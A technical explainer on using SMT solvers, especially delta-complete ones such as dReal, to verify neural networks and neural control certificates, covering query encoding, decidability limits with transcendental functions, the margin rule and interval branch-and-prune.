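# Delta-complete SMT solvers for verifying nonlinear neural network properties

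## What an SMT solver is asked when it verifies a neural network

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. Testing cannot prove this because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and tests cover only finitely many, so a network that passes a million tests may still fail on an untested input. One way to get a proof is to write the network and the safety condition as a logical formula and pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. This is a program that decides whether a formula over some theory, here the arithmetic of the real numbers, has a solution, meaning values for its variables that make it true.

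The translation works because a feed-forward network is a chain of arithmetic operations. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function, very often the ReLU, max(0, a). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, turns every neuron into a small formula that ties its inputs to its output, then joins the small formulas with "and". One of his examples has two inputs and a single ReLU:

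a = 2x₁ + x₂, y = max(0, a).

The second equation becomes "either a > 0 and y = a, or a ≤ 0 and y = 0". Each solution of the joined formula gives the input, intermediate values and output of one run of the network. The formula is easy to write down because it grows only linearly with the number of neurons and connections, but solving it is harder.

A safety condition has the form "for all inputs in this box, this inequality holds". For the toy network, it might be that y ≤ 3.5 whenever x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi takes a more serious example from work on aircraft collision avoidance, where a network scores possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the lowest score. If the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than one's own, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500.

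### Why the solver gets the negation

A solver looks for one solution, and a "for all" statement does not have that form. Its negation does. The condition holds for every input in the box exactly when no input in the box violates it, so the user gives the solver a description of a violation. This negated condition is the query. For the toy network it reads:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, a = 2x₁ + x₂, (a > 0 and y = a) or (a ≤ 0 and y = 0), y > 3.5.

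If the solver returns unsat, the query has no solution, which proves that the network meets the safety condition. If it returns sat, it also returns a solution, which is a counterexample. In this example the answer is unsat, because y never exceeds 3, and the condition holds with a margin of 0.5. If the condition had been y ≤ 2.5, the solver could have returned x₁ = x₂ = 1, where y = 3. The naming often confuses newcomers, because "satisfiable" sounds like good news but here means that the network is unsafe.

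An outsider can check a sat answer far more easily than an unsat one, by running the network on the counterexample. The annual competition for verification tools uses this check when two tools disagree. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the burden of proof falls on the tool claiming a violation, and the organisers rerun the network on the input it supplied. An unsat answer has no such quick test, so anyone who relies on it must trust the solver. The scoring reflects this risk by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 points awarded for a correct one.

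### How the solver searches

An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with a theory solver. The SAT solver handles the "and", "or" and "not" of the formula and treats each inequality only as a variable that is either true or false. The theory solver does the arithmetic, but only for lists of constraints that must all hold at once. For linear constraints, the theory solver is typically a version of the simplex algorithm from linear programming.

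In the toy query, the SAT solver might first try the case a > 0 and y = a. The theory solver combines these constraints with the others, finds that a can be at most 3, and reports a contradiction with y > 3.5. The SMT solver then adds a clause that rules out this case, and the SAT solver tries the other one, a ≤ 0 and y = 0, which also contradicts y > 3.5. No cases remain, so the answer is unsat. If the theory solver had found values that satisfied all the constraints in either case, the loop would have stopped with sat.

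A solver can easily check the two cases of a single ReLU, but every ReLU whose sign the input box does not settle has two cases of its own, and n of them give up to 2ⁿ combinations. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) noted in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* that SMT-based verification had until recently handled only networks of fewer than ten neurons. Reluplex, a solver that postpones the ReLU case splits for as long as it can, made it possible to verify larger networks. NeuralSAT, which took second place in the 2025 competition, still pairs a SAT-style search with a theory solver, which rules out combinations by computing bounds on the network's values.

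### Soundness and completeness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A verifier that is sound but incomplete may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

Neither soundness nor completeness is worth much alone. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound, and one that always answers "safe" is technically complete, though dangerous. Soundness is essential for a safety argument, whereas a lack of completeness only leaves some true properties unproved. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, describes how this happens in methods that enclose the network's possible outputs in conservative bounds. If the bounds satisfy the property, so does the network, but if they are too loose, the method answers "don't know" even though the property is true.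 Completeness also doesn't limit how long a solver may take to find a proof.

The formula itself can introduce the same trade-off. Albarghouthi encodes the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), in linear arithmetic by covering its curve with rectangles. For any input between 0 and 1, the formula allows every output between σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) ≈ 0.731. An unsat answer is still a proof, because the rectangles contain every point on the curve, but a sat answer may be spurious. For example, σ(x) ≤ 0.7 holds for all x between 0 and 0.5, since σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622, but the formula allows a false counterexample in which x = 0.5 and the output is 0.72.

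### Three kinds of formula

What a solver can promise depends on which functions appear in the query.

For a network with ReLU or max-pooling and a linear safety condition, the query is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of linear constraints with "either/or" choices between them. Deciding such queries is NP-complete, but exact procedures handle many large formulas well.

A query belongs to nonlinear real arithmetic when it contains products of variables, as happens with networks that use a square activation and with many models of physical systems. Exact procedures exist for polynomials too, but the best known ones have worst-case running times that are doubly exponential in the size of the formula.

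The last kind of query contains transcendental functions such as exp, tanh and sin. Some come from the network itself, if it uses tanh, sigmoid or softmax (which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities). Others come from the physics of the system being modeled, such as the sines and cosines that describe a pendulum or a vehicle. No known solver answers every query of this kind exactly. Solvers usually aim for delta-completeness instead, which means that an unsat answer is exact but a sat answer holds only up to a numerical tolerance.

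A single function can change a query from one kind to another. If a pure ReLU controller steers a pendulum, the query becomes transcendental once the formula includes the pendulum's equation. Designers sometimes avoid this by changing the model. For one benchmark listed by Kaulen and colleagues, on the stability of a small drone under a neural controller, the proposers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a ReLU network trained to approximate them, which removed every trigonometric function. A proof then covers the approximation and not the original equations.

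### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Many of the hardest queries come from control, where the question is how the system steered by the network behaves over all future time, rather than what the network outputs once. Suppose the state x changes according to ẋ = f(x), where f includes the controller. Simulating every trajectory forever is impossible, but a certificate turns the problem into inequalities about single states that an SMT solver can check.

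A Lyapunov function certifies stability. Let the equilibrium be x = 0. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, require a function V with V(0) = 0 and, for every other state in the region of interest,

V(x) > 0 and V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

V behaves like energy. Away from the equilibrium, V is positive and its rate of change along a trajectory, V̇, is negative. The system is therefore asymptotically stable, meaning that trajectories that start close enough to the equilibrium stay near it and converge to it.

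For the one-dimensional system ẋ = −x + x³ with V(x) = x², the derivative V̇(x) = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. On the region |x| ≤ 0.9, the query "x ≠ 0 and V̇(x) ≥ 0" is unsat, and so is "x ≠ 0 and V(x) ≤ 0". On |x| ≤ 1.5, the first query is sat. At x = 1.2, for example, V̇ is about +1.27, and the trajectory starting there does move away from the origin. V̇ shrinks to zero as x approaches the equilibrium, so the condition has no positive margin near the origin. This isn't a problem for an exact solver, but it is a serious obstacle for one that works with a tolerance.

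Abate and colleagues use this pair of queries, one for each inequality, with a neural network as V. A learner fits the network to sampled states, the solver Z3 searches the whole region for a violation, and any counterexample is added to the training samples. For a two-dimensional system on a disc of radius 100, a network with two hidden neurons needed three rounds and two counterexamples before Z3 returned unsat. The activations and dynamics were polynomial, so both of Z3's answers were exact. They note that the delta-complete alternative is sound but may return spurious counterexamples.

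A barrier function certifies that a system never enters an unsafe set. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, describe a system in which a language model proposes certificates and solvers check them. They use the following conditions on a barrier B, in continuous time:

- B(x) ≥ 0 on every initial state;
- B(x) < 0 on every unsafe state;
- wherever B(x) = 0, the gradient ∇B(x) is nonzero and Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x) > 0.

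A trajectory starts where B is at least zero and could reach an unsafe state only if B fell below zero. This cannot happen, because B is increasing along the trajectory whenever it equals zero. Some papers reverse the signs, so it is worth checking the convention before comparing two certificates.

For a one-dimensional example, let ẋ = −sin x, with initial states |x| ≤ 0.5, unsafe states 1.5 ≤ x ≤ 2, and B(x) = 1 − x². B is at least 0.75 on the initial states and at most −1.25 on the unsafe states. It is zero only at x = ±1, where its gradient −2x is nonzero and Ḃ(x) = 2x sin x is about 1.68. All the queries are therefore unsat, including the derivative query "1 − x² = 0 and 2x sin x ≤ 0", which contains a sine from the dynamics even though B is a polynomial.

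When the controller is not yet fixed, engineers use a control barrier function B. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) requires only that, at each state with B(x) ≥ 0, the best admissible control input makes Ḃ(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0, where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall while it is positive, but when it reaches zero, some admissible input must keep it from falling further.

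### Why the derivative makes the query nonlinear

The conditions on the values of V and B involve only the certificate's output. The derivative condition is harder because it contains the product of the certificate's gradient and the dynamics. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product with one factor per layer, and each factor contains the derivative of that layer's activation function.

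Even the simplest dynamics do not help much. Take ẋ = −x and a certificate built from two tanh neurons, N(x) = tanh(x − 1) − tanh(x + 1), with V(x) = N(x) − N(0). This is a valid Lyapunov function, and its derivative condition is

V̇(x) = −x · (tanh²(x + 1) − tanh²(x − 1)) < 0 for x ≠ 0.

Although the dynamics are linear and the network has only two neurons, the query multiplies the state by squares of tanh. Polynomial activations avoid tanh but raise the degree. Two hidden layers of squares make V a polynomial of degree 4, and with quadratic dynamics V̇ can reach degree 5. A ReLU certificate has a constant gradient on each linear piece, so with linear dynamics V̇ is piecewise linear. But the gradient does not exist where the pieces meet, and the theorem that Cao and colleagues use assumes a continuously differentiable certificate. In discrete time, the difference V(F(x)) − V(x), where F(x)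 is the next state, replaces the derivative. This difference is piecewise linear for a ReLU certificate with ReLU dynamics.

Cao and colleagues give an example in which the derivative condition was the only one of four that SMT solvers failed to prove. The system has two state variables and a cosine in its dynamics, and the barrier is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂². Exact solvers proved the limits on the control input and the signs of B on the initial and unsafe sets. The derivative condition contains cos x₁, which Z3 and Yices do not support. dReal, a delta-complete solver, supports it but needs finite bounds on the variables, which here range over the whole plane. The remaining solver, cvc5, reached its 30-second limit. A proof in the proof assistant Lean then established that the condition holds with a margin of at least 0.3.

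## What a delta-complete answer guarantees

An exact solver would stop on every query and return the correct answer. Such a solver exists for polynomials. None can exist for sine, at least when variables range over the whole real line, and nobody knows whether one can exist for exp. Delta-completeness is a weaker requirement that programs can meet for almost every function that verification needs.

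### Polynomials, sine and exp

A class of formulas is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly reports whether any given formula in the class is true. Tarski proved in 1948 that formulas built from real variables with addition, multiplication and comparisons are decidable. This covers every query in nonlinear real arithmetic, though the algorithms may be slow.

Adding sine destroys decidability, because sin(πx) = 0 exactly when x is an integer. A formula about real numbers can therefore force its variables to be integers. Zuliani, in *Nonlinear Real Arithmetic and δ-Satisfiability*, gives this example:

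sin²(πx) + sin²(πy) + sin²(πz) = 0 and x³ + y³ = z³.

A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so x, y and z must be integers. The formula has easy solutions such as x = 0, y = z = 1, but adding the constraints x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1 turns it into the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem. The same method encodes every polynomial equation in integers, and no algorithm can decide for all such equations whether a solution exists. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, conclude that no algorithm decides all queries with addition, multiplication and sine.

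This argument needs variables that range over the whole real line, because a bounded interval contains only finitely many integers and a program could try each one. But bounds alone don't make every query decidable. For any computer program, let c be 2⁻ⁿ if the program halts at step n, and 0 if it never halts. Running the program for i steps gives c to within 2⁻ⁱ, so c can be approximated to any precision. But no algorithm can always decide whether c > 0, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The query "c > 0" has no variables to bound, and the difficulty is in comparing c exactly with zero. Gao and colleagues state that, for formulas over arbitrary computable functions, the problem is undecidable if either the bounds or the tolerance is removed.

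Whether the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exp is decidable has been an open question since the 1950s, known as Tarski's exponential function problem. Tarski conjectured that it is, according to *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026). Macintyre and Wilkie proved in 1996 that he was right if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, Schanuel's conjecture rules out algebraic coincidences between numbers and their exponentials. It states that if the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) are not related by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The conjecture remains unproven, and D'Aquino and Eterović still assume it for their main theorem in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026).

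Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reach the 1996 result by showing that, under Schanuel's conjecture, a fixed set of axioms proves or refutes every statement about the reals with exp. A program can then list the consequences of the axioms until it finds either the given statement or its negation. The axioms hold for the real numbers whether or not the conjecture does, so anything the program finds is correct. The conjecture only ensures that the search ends. *On the Decidability of Monadic Theories of Arithmetic Predicates* (2024) notes that Macintyre and Wilkie's own algorithm also needs the conjecture for termination but not for correctness.

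Some small fragments are decidable without assuming any unproven conjecture. *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers* (2025) describes a procedure for queries that are polynomial except for one constraint y = f(x), where f is a suitable transcendental function of one variable. A network with more than a handful of tanh neurons is far outside that fragment.

### What this means for sigmoid and tanh networks

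Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) prove in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that an algorithm for verifying all networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations exists if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes, meaning that the reals with exp are decidable. NLReLU is the function ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One half of the proof translates the activation functions into formulas with exp. The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (exp(x) + 1) · y = exp(x), and tanh and NLReLU have similar translations. A procedure that could decide formulas with exp could therefore verify these networks.

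The other half takes more ingenuity, because a network contains only weighted sums and activations, while Tarski's problem also involves products. Isac and colleagues first recover the logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x,

and NLReLU supplies the third term on the left. For x ≥ 1, NLReLU applied to x − 1 gives ln x at once. Multiplication follows, since for positive numbers c = ab exactly when ln c = ln a + ln b, and a case split deals with the signs. With products and logarithms available, they construct the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that deciding formulas with this one function would be enough to settle Tarski's problem.

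The second half relies on NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues say they hope to remove that reliance. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, then, a positive answer to Tarski's question would give an exact verification algorithm, but a negative answer would not rule one out. Whether verification of tanh networks is decidable therefore remains open. Isac and colleagues report an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoidal networks with a single hidden layer. For deeper ones, they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer.

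### The δ-weakening of a query

In the halting example, approximating c is easy and only the exact comparison with zero is impossible, so we could stop requiring a solver to make that comparison. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) turned this idea into a definition in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*.

The query is first put into a standard form. Every variable has a bounded interval, and the constraints are groups of equations f(x) = 0. A solution must satisfy at least one equation in every group. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes the equation g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable between 0 and some number larger than the maximum of g. For a strict inequality, v must be greater than 0.

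The δ-weakening replaces each equation f(x) = 0 by |f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a positive rational number. Equivalently, each equation becomes f(x) = c with its own constant c, where |c| ≤ δ, and the weakened query has a solution if some choice of these constants gives one. For an inequality, the new variable v drops out again and g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) states the definition in this form. The intervals of the original variables do not change.

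The bounded δ-SMT problem is then to return one of two answers:

- unsat, if the query has no solution;
- delta-sat, if the δ-weakening has a solution.

A procedure is delta-complete if it always stops with an answer that is correct in this sense. Both conditions hold when the query has no solution but its weakening does, so either answer is correct in that case. At least one condition always holds, because every solution of the query also solves the weakening.

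For x between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.001, the weakening of the query x² + m ≤ 0 is x² + m ≤ 0.001.

| m | Query has a solution | Weakening has a solution | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | yes (x = 0.5) | yes | delta-sat |
| 0.0004 | no | yes (x = 0) | unsat or delta-sat |
| 0.01 | no | no | unsat |

In the middle row, two delta-complete solvers may disagree without either having a bug. The same solver may even change its answer after an update that alters how it splits the region.

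### The margin rule

Suppose the safety condition is f(x) > 0 for every x in a closed, bounded box, where f is continuous. The query is f(x) ≤ 0, and its weakening is f(x) ≤ δ. Let the margin be the minimum of f over the box.

If the margin is greater than δ, no point satisfies f(x) ≤ δ. Delta-sat would then be wrong, so a delta-complete procedure, which always stops, must return unsat. If the margin is between 0 and δ, the condition is true but the weakened formula f(x) ≤ δ has a solution, so the solver may return either answer. If f is zero or negative somewhere, only delta-sat is correct.

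For the toy network, the condition written as a single function is 3.5 − max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) > 0, with a margin of 0.5. The solver must therefore return unsat for any δ below 0.5, but with a δ of 0.6 it could return delta-sat even though the network is safe.

The same reasoning works for queries with several constraints. In the barrier example for ẋ = −sin x, the derivative query was "1 − x² = 0 and 2x sin x ≤ 0". With δ = 0.01, the weakened equation confines |x| to between about 0.995 and 1.005. In that range 2x sin x is at least 1.66, far above the weakened inequality's limit of 0.01, so the answer must be unsat.

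In the Lyapunov example, by contrast, no value of δ forces the solver to return unsat, although the condition is true. On |x| ≤ 0.9, V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²) approaches zero at the equilibrium, and every nonzero x with V̇ ≥ −δ satisfies the weakened query. For δ = 0.001, these are the nonzero points within about 0.022 of the origin. A smaller δ shrinks this neighbourhood but does not eliminate it.

An unsat answer is an exact statement about the original query at any δ, so a smaller δ does not make it more trustworthy. A smaller δ instead extends the set of true conditions that the procedure must prove. Unsat also does not show that the margin exceeds δ, because the procedure may return unsat when the margin is smaller. Only delta-sat gives exact information about δ. It establishes that f(x) ≤ δ somewhere in the box, which refutes the stronger claim that the condition holds with a margin above δ.

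A continuous function that is positive on a closed, bounded box has a positive minimum, so for every true condition of the form f(x) > 0 on such a box, some δ is small enough to guarantee a proof. Gao and colleagues suggest using this in theorem proving by retrying with a smaller δ after each delta-sat answer. If f is negative somewhere, a sufficiently accurate evaluation at such a point reveals the violation. If the minimum of f is exactly zero, no δ is small enough to settle whether the condition holds.

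Where exact solving is undecidable, no general test can determine beforehand whether a query falls in the overlap. Gao and colleagues call a query δ-robust if it has a solution whenever its weakening has one. If an algorithm could recognise δ-robust queries, combining it with the delta-complete procedure would give an exact solver, which is impossible in this setting. A query that failed the test would have no solution, because every query with a solution is δ-robust. For a query that passed, the delta-complete answer would be exact.

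Quasi-decidability is an alternative notion that allows a procedure to run forever on queries that are not robust. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski proved that satisfiability of equations with real-analytic functions on bounded regions is quasi-decidable. A delta-complete procedure, by contrast, always stops but may return a delta-sat answer that does not settle the original query.

Gao and colleagues argue that delta-sat is informative in its own right, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly be considered safe in practice. This argument holds when δ corresponds to a disturbance the system could really meet. But δ perturbs the numerical terms of the formula, and whoever writes the formula chooses their scale. The constraints f(x) ≤ 0 and 1000 · f(x) ≤ 0 have the same solutions, yet at δ = 0.001 the first becomes f(x) ≤ 0.001 and the second becomes f(x) ≤ 0.000001.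 Gao and colleagues also note that their argument does not apply to theorem proving, where there is no physical system to be robust.

### Why a delta-complete procedure exists

Gao and colleagues prove that a program can provide this guarantee for any finite collection of computable functions.

A real function f is computable here if a program can output f(x) to any requested accuracy, given sufficiently accurate rational approximations of x. Polynomials, exp, sin, absolute value, minimum and maximum are computable, as are their compositions and the solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations. ReLU and tanh networks are therefore computable. All computable functions are continuous. A step function is not computable because, when x is exactly at the jump, no approximation of x is accurate enough to determine the function's value.

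Every computable function on a closed, bounded region has a computable modulus of continuity, a rule that converts a desired output accuracy into an input distance. Any two inputs closer than that distance have outputs that differ by less than the desired accuracy. If f has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between the inputs, then inputs within δ/(4L) of each other have outputs within δ/4 of each other. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

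Suppose first that the query has a single equation g(x) = 0, and that every variable is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The procedure uses the modulus of continuity of g to find a spacing ε such that g changes by less than δ/4 between any two points closer than ε. It lays a grid with that spacing over the cube, so every point of the cube is less than ε from a grid point. At each grid point a, it approximates g(a) with an error of less than δ/8 and checks whether the absolute value of the approximation is below δ/2.

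If some grid point a passes the check, then

|g(a)| < δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8,

which is less than δ. So a solves the weakened query, and the procedure returns delta-sat. If a lies on an edge of the box that the original query left out, continuity provides a point just inside where |g| is still below δ.

If every grid point fails the check, then |g(a)| > δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 at all of them. An arbitrary point x of the cube has a grid point nearer than ε, where g differs by less than δ/4, and so

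|g(x)| > 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8.

Since g is never zero, the query has no solution, and the procedure returns unsat. Finitely many evaluations have ruled out infinitely many points.

With several groups of equations, a grid point passes if each group has at least one equation that passes there. If a grid point fails, some group has no passing equation, and by the same calculation no equation in that group can hold at any nearby point.

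For example, the equation tanh x = 0.78 has no solution between 0 and 1, because tanh 1 ≈ 0.7616. The two sides differ by at least about 0.0184. With δ = 0.1, the check accepts a grid point if the approximate difference there is below 0.05, and the error in that approximation is below 0.0125. The grid point x = 1 passes, so the answer is delta-sat. With δ = 0.01, the threshold drops to 0.005 and the error bound to 0.00125. Every grid point fails, so the answer is unsat.

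The procedure compares a rational approximation with δ/2, so it never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero. Whichever way the comparison goes, the slack on either side absorbs the approximation error. The unsat case depends entirely on the error bounds, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without a guaranteed limit on rounding error, would not justify the last inequality.

### What the grid costs

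As a method of solving queries, the grid is hopeless in all but the smallest cases. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant 10 on the unit cube and δ = 0.001. The spacing is then

δ/(4L) = 0.001/40 = 0.000025,

or 40,000 steps along each axis. In two dimensions the grid has about 1.6 billion points. In six dimensions it has about 4 × 10²⁷. A computer that evaluated a billion points per second would finish the two-dimensional grid in under two seconds and would need about 130 billion years for the other. Halving δ doubles the number of steps along every axis, which multiplies the six-dimensional grid by 64.

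The dimension is the number of variables in the formula, which may be larger than the number of network inputs, for example if the formula has a separate variable for the value of every neuron. Practical solvers avoid the uniform grid and use interval constraint propagation, which can discard large boxes at once where the constraints clearly fail.

### NP-completeness and the depth of the network

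A problem is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The grid has an enormous number of points, but each one takes few bits to write down. With 40,000 steps per axis, a coordinate takes 16 bits, so a point in six dimensions takes 96. To check a proposed point, the program only has to evaluate the functions there to within δ/8.

Gao and colleagues show that the bounded δ-SMT problem is NP-complete for functions computable in polynomial time, such as addition, multiplication, exp and sin. Piecewise-linear queries are already NP-complete, so once a tolerance is allowed, adding exp and sin does not raise the worst-case complexity class. If the formula contains solutions of Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, the problem is in PSPACE, a class that includes NP, and is PSPACE-complete for some of these equations.

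The theorem requires a fixed, finite set of functions and a fixed interval for all the variables, and the left-hand side of each equation must be a member of the set. This matters for networks because a query cannot nest the functions to arbitrary depth. The restriction is needed because the computation required to evaluate nested functions can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. For example, squaring 3 ten times in succession gives 3¹⁰²⁴, which has 489 digits, and twenty squarings give a number with about half a million digits.

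A deep network is such a nesting. Gao and colleagues call the restriction technical, because one can always choose a set that contains the compositions of interest. This works for a particular network, since the whole network can count as a single function in the set. But the theorem then describes only how the difficulty grows as the logical structure of the query around that network grows, not how it changes when the network goes from four layers to forty.

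Another result partly fills the gap. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding the range of a network's output over a set of inputs, up to an error ε, is NP-complete in the tolerance and the network's size (including depth) when the activations are Lipschitz-continuous, such as sigmoid or ReLU. They also show how to reduce any linear condition on the outputs to this problem by appending a number of neurons proportional to the condition's length. The reduction does not cover the derivative condition of a Lyapunov or barrier function, which is not linear in the network's outputs because it multiplies the network's gradient by the dynamics.

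One can also remove the nesting by giving each neuron its own variable and equation, which keeps every equation short however deep the network is. This weakens the guarantee, because the δ-weakening now relaxes every equation separately and the later layers amplify the errors. In a chain of ten neurons that each double their input, if each equation may be off by δ, the final output may be off by (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512)δ = 1023δ, which is more than 1 for δ = 0.001. The solver could then return delta-sat even if a condition on this output holds with a margin of 1. For such a formula, the simple margin rule no longer applies, and the margin has to exceed the accumulated error.

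Isac and colleagues point out this difference between a tolerance on the output alone and a tolerance on every neuron, and leave the relation between the two to future work. So for networks of growing depth, the complexity of the tolerant problem depends on where the tolerance is applied, and the theorem of Gao and colleagues alone does not determine it.

### Why the variables need bounds

The decidability proof uses the bounds twice. First, a grid with a fixed spacing is finite only on a bounded region. Second, on an unbounded region, there may be no single spacing that keeps a function's change between neighbouring grid points within δ/4. For example, x² gets steeper without limit, so any fixed spacing is too wide once x is large enough.

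The margin rule also may not guarantee a proof when the domain is unbounded. The condition 1/(1 + x²) > 0 is true for every real x, but the left side falls below any given δ > 0 when x is large. The condition therefore has no positive margin, and the solver may return delta-sat at every δ. For |x| ≤ 100, the margin is about 0.0001, and the solver must prove the condition if δ is smaller than that margin.

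Gao and colleagues state that the δ-relaxed problem without bounds is undecidable in general, so a better algorithm would not remove the requirement. They consider bounds a reasonable restriction because real-valued quantities in practical problems usually have a known range, as network inputs normally do. But a certificate meant to hold on the whole plane, like the one Cao and colleagues used to test dReal, does not fit the restriction. Its user must either accept a proof that covers only a bounded region or find another method for the states outside it.

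Variables for a network's internal values also need bounds. The output of a tanh neuron always lies between −1 and 1, but the range of a weighted sum must be computed from the ranges of its inputs. If that range is too narrow, it excludes values that the network takes, and the solver can correctly return unsat for the formula even though the network violates the safety condition.

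## How an interval solver reaches its answer

Interval constraint propagation evaluates a function on whole boxes rather than at individual grid points. A box consists of one interval for each variable.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges in place of numbers. If u lies in [1, 2] and v lies in [3, 5], then u + v lies in [4, 7] and u − v lies in [−4, −1]. The general rules are:

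- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]

To bound an increasing function such as exp or tanh over an interval, the solver only has to evaluate it at the two endpoints. For sine, the solver must also check whether a peak or trough falls inside the interval.

Applying such rules to each operation in the formula for f gives an interval extension of f, written ♯f. For any box B, ♯f(B) is an interval that contains every value f takes on B. If ♯f(B) does not contain 0, the equation f = 0 has no solution in B. But because ♯f(B) may be wider than the true range of f on B, it can contain 0 even when there is no solution.

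### Branch-and-prune

Pruning means cutting away parts of a box that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x is in [1, 2] and y is in [0, 4]. On the upper half of y's interval, [2, 4], the square lies in [4, 16], so

x − y² lies in [1 − 16, 2 − 4] = [−15, −2].

This interval excludes 0, so the solver can shrink y's interval to [0, 2].

A sharper operator, box-consistent pruning, tests single values of y against the whole interval for x. The interval [1, 2] − y² contains 0 only if y² is between 1 and 2, so y's interval shrinks to [1, √2] in one step.

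Pruning alone rarely finishes the job, so the algorithm alternates it with splitting:

1. Put the starting box on a stack.
2. If the stack is empty, return unsat.
3. Otherwise, take the top box off the stack.
4. Prune it with each constraint in turn until none of them shrinks it further.
5. If nothing is left of the box, go back to step 2.
6. If some side is at least ε long, split that side in two, put both halves on the stack and go back to step 2.
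7. Otherwise, return delta-sat with the small box that remains.

The width ε must be small enough that each constraint function changes by less than δ between any two points in a box of that width. In the example, x − y² changes by at most 9ε across such a box, since its slope has size 1 in x and at most 8 in y, reached at y = 4. For δ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 is small enough.

Suppose the solver always splits x and takes the left half first. After one split, x is in [1, 1.5] and pruning cuts y to [1, 1.225]. After seven splits, x is in [1, 1.0078] and y is in [1, 1.0039]. Both sides are now shorter than 0.01, so the solver returns delta-sat. The box happens to contain the exact solution x = y = 1, but the algorithm establishes only that x − y² is within 0.1 of zero throughout the box.

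*Satisfiability Modulo ODEs*, by Gao, Kong and Clarke, extends the method to ordinary differential equations (ODEs). Its algorithm compares the width of ♯f(B) directly with δ and needs no separate ε. Five splits are then enough here, because they reduce ♯f(B) to [−0.031, 0.031], which is narrower than 0.1. In practice, the output is also a box. For the equation sin(x) + cos(y) = z, with all three variables between 0 and 10 and δ = 0.001, the sample output in dReal's documentation is a box whose sides are all shorter than 0.0007.

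### What a pruning operator must satisfy

Gao and colleagues call a pruning operator well-defined if it meets three conditions for every box B and every constraint f = 0:

- It never enlarges a box: the result lies inside B.
- It keeps only boxes that may contain a zero: if the result is a non-empty box B′, then ♯f(B′) contains 0.
- It never discards a solution: every point of B where f = 0 is still in the result.

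Their theorem states that, for every δ, some ε makes branch-and-prune delta-complete if and only if the pruning operator is well-defined.

These conditions are enough. The algorithm must stop because splitting shrinks the boxes and pruning never enlarges them. If it returns unsat, it has emptied every piece of the starting box, and since pruning never discards a solution, the box contained none. If it returns delta-sat, the last box is so small that f changes by less than δ across it, and ♯f of that box contains 0, so f should be within δ of zero there.

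Gao and colleagues show that the conditions are necessary by dropping each in turn and constructing an operator that fails:

- An operator that may enlarge boxes can return the starting box every time. The algorithm then splits the same box forever.
- Suppose an operator may keep a box that cannot contain a zero. For the equation x² + 1 = 0 on [−1, 1], it can shrink the interval to the single point x = 1. The algorithm returns delta-sat with that point, although x² + 1 equals 2 there. For δ below 1 the answer itself is wrong, since x² + 1 is never less than 1.
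- An operator that may discard solutions can empty every box. The algorithm then returns unsat for every query, including those that have solutions.

The theorem's argument for delta-sat assumes that ♯f(B) is close to the true range of f on small boxes, but the definition of an interval extension does not require this. An extension that returned [−1000, 1000] for every box would fit the definition. An operator that never pruned anything would then count as well-defined, and the algorithm would return delta-sat for x² + 1 = 0. Gao and colleagues fix this in their ODE paper by requiring the width of ♯f(B) to shrink at least in proportion to the box until it reaches δ.

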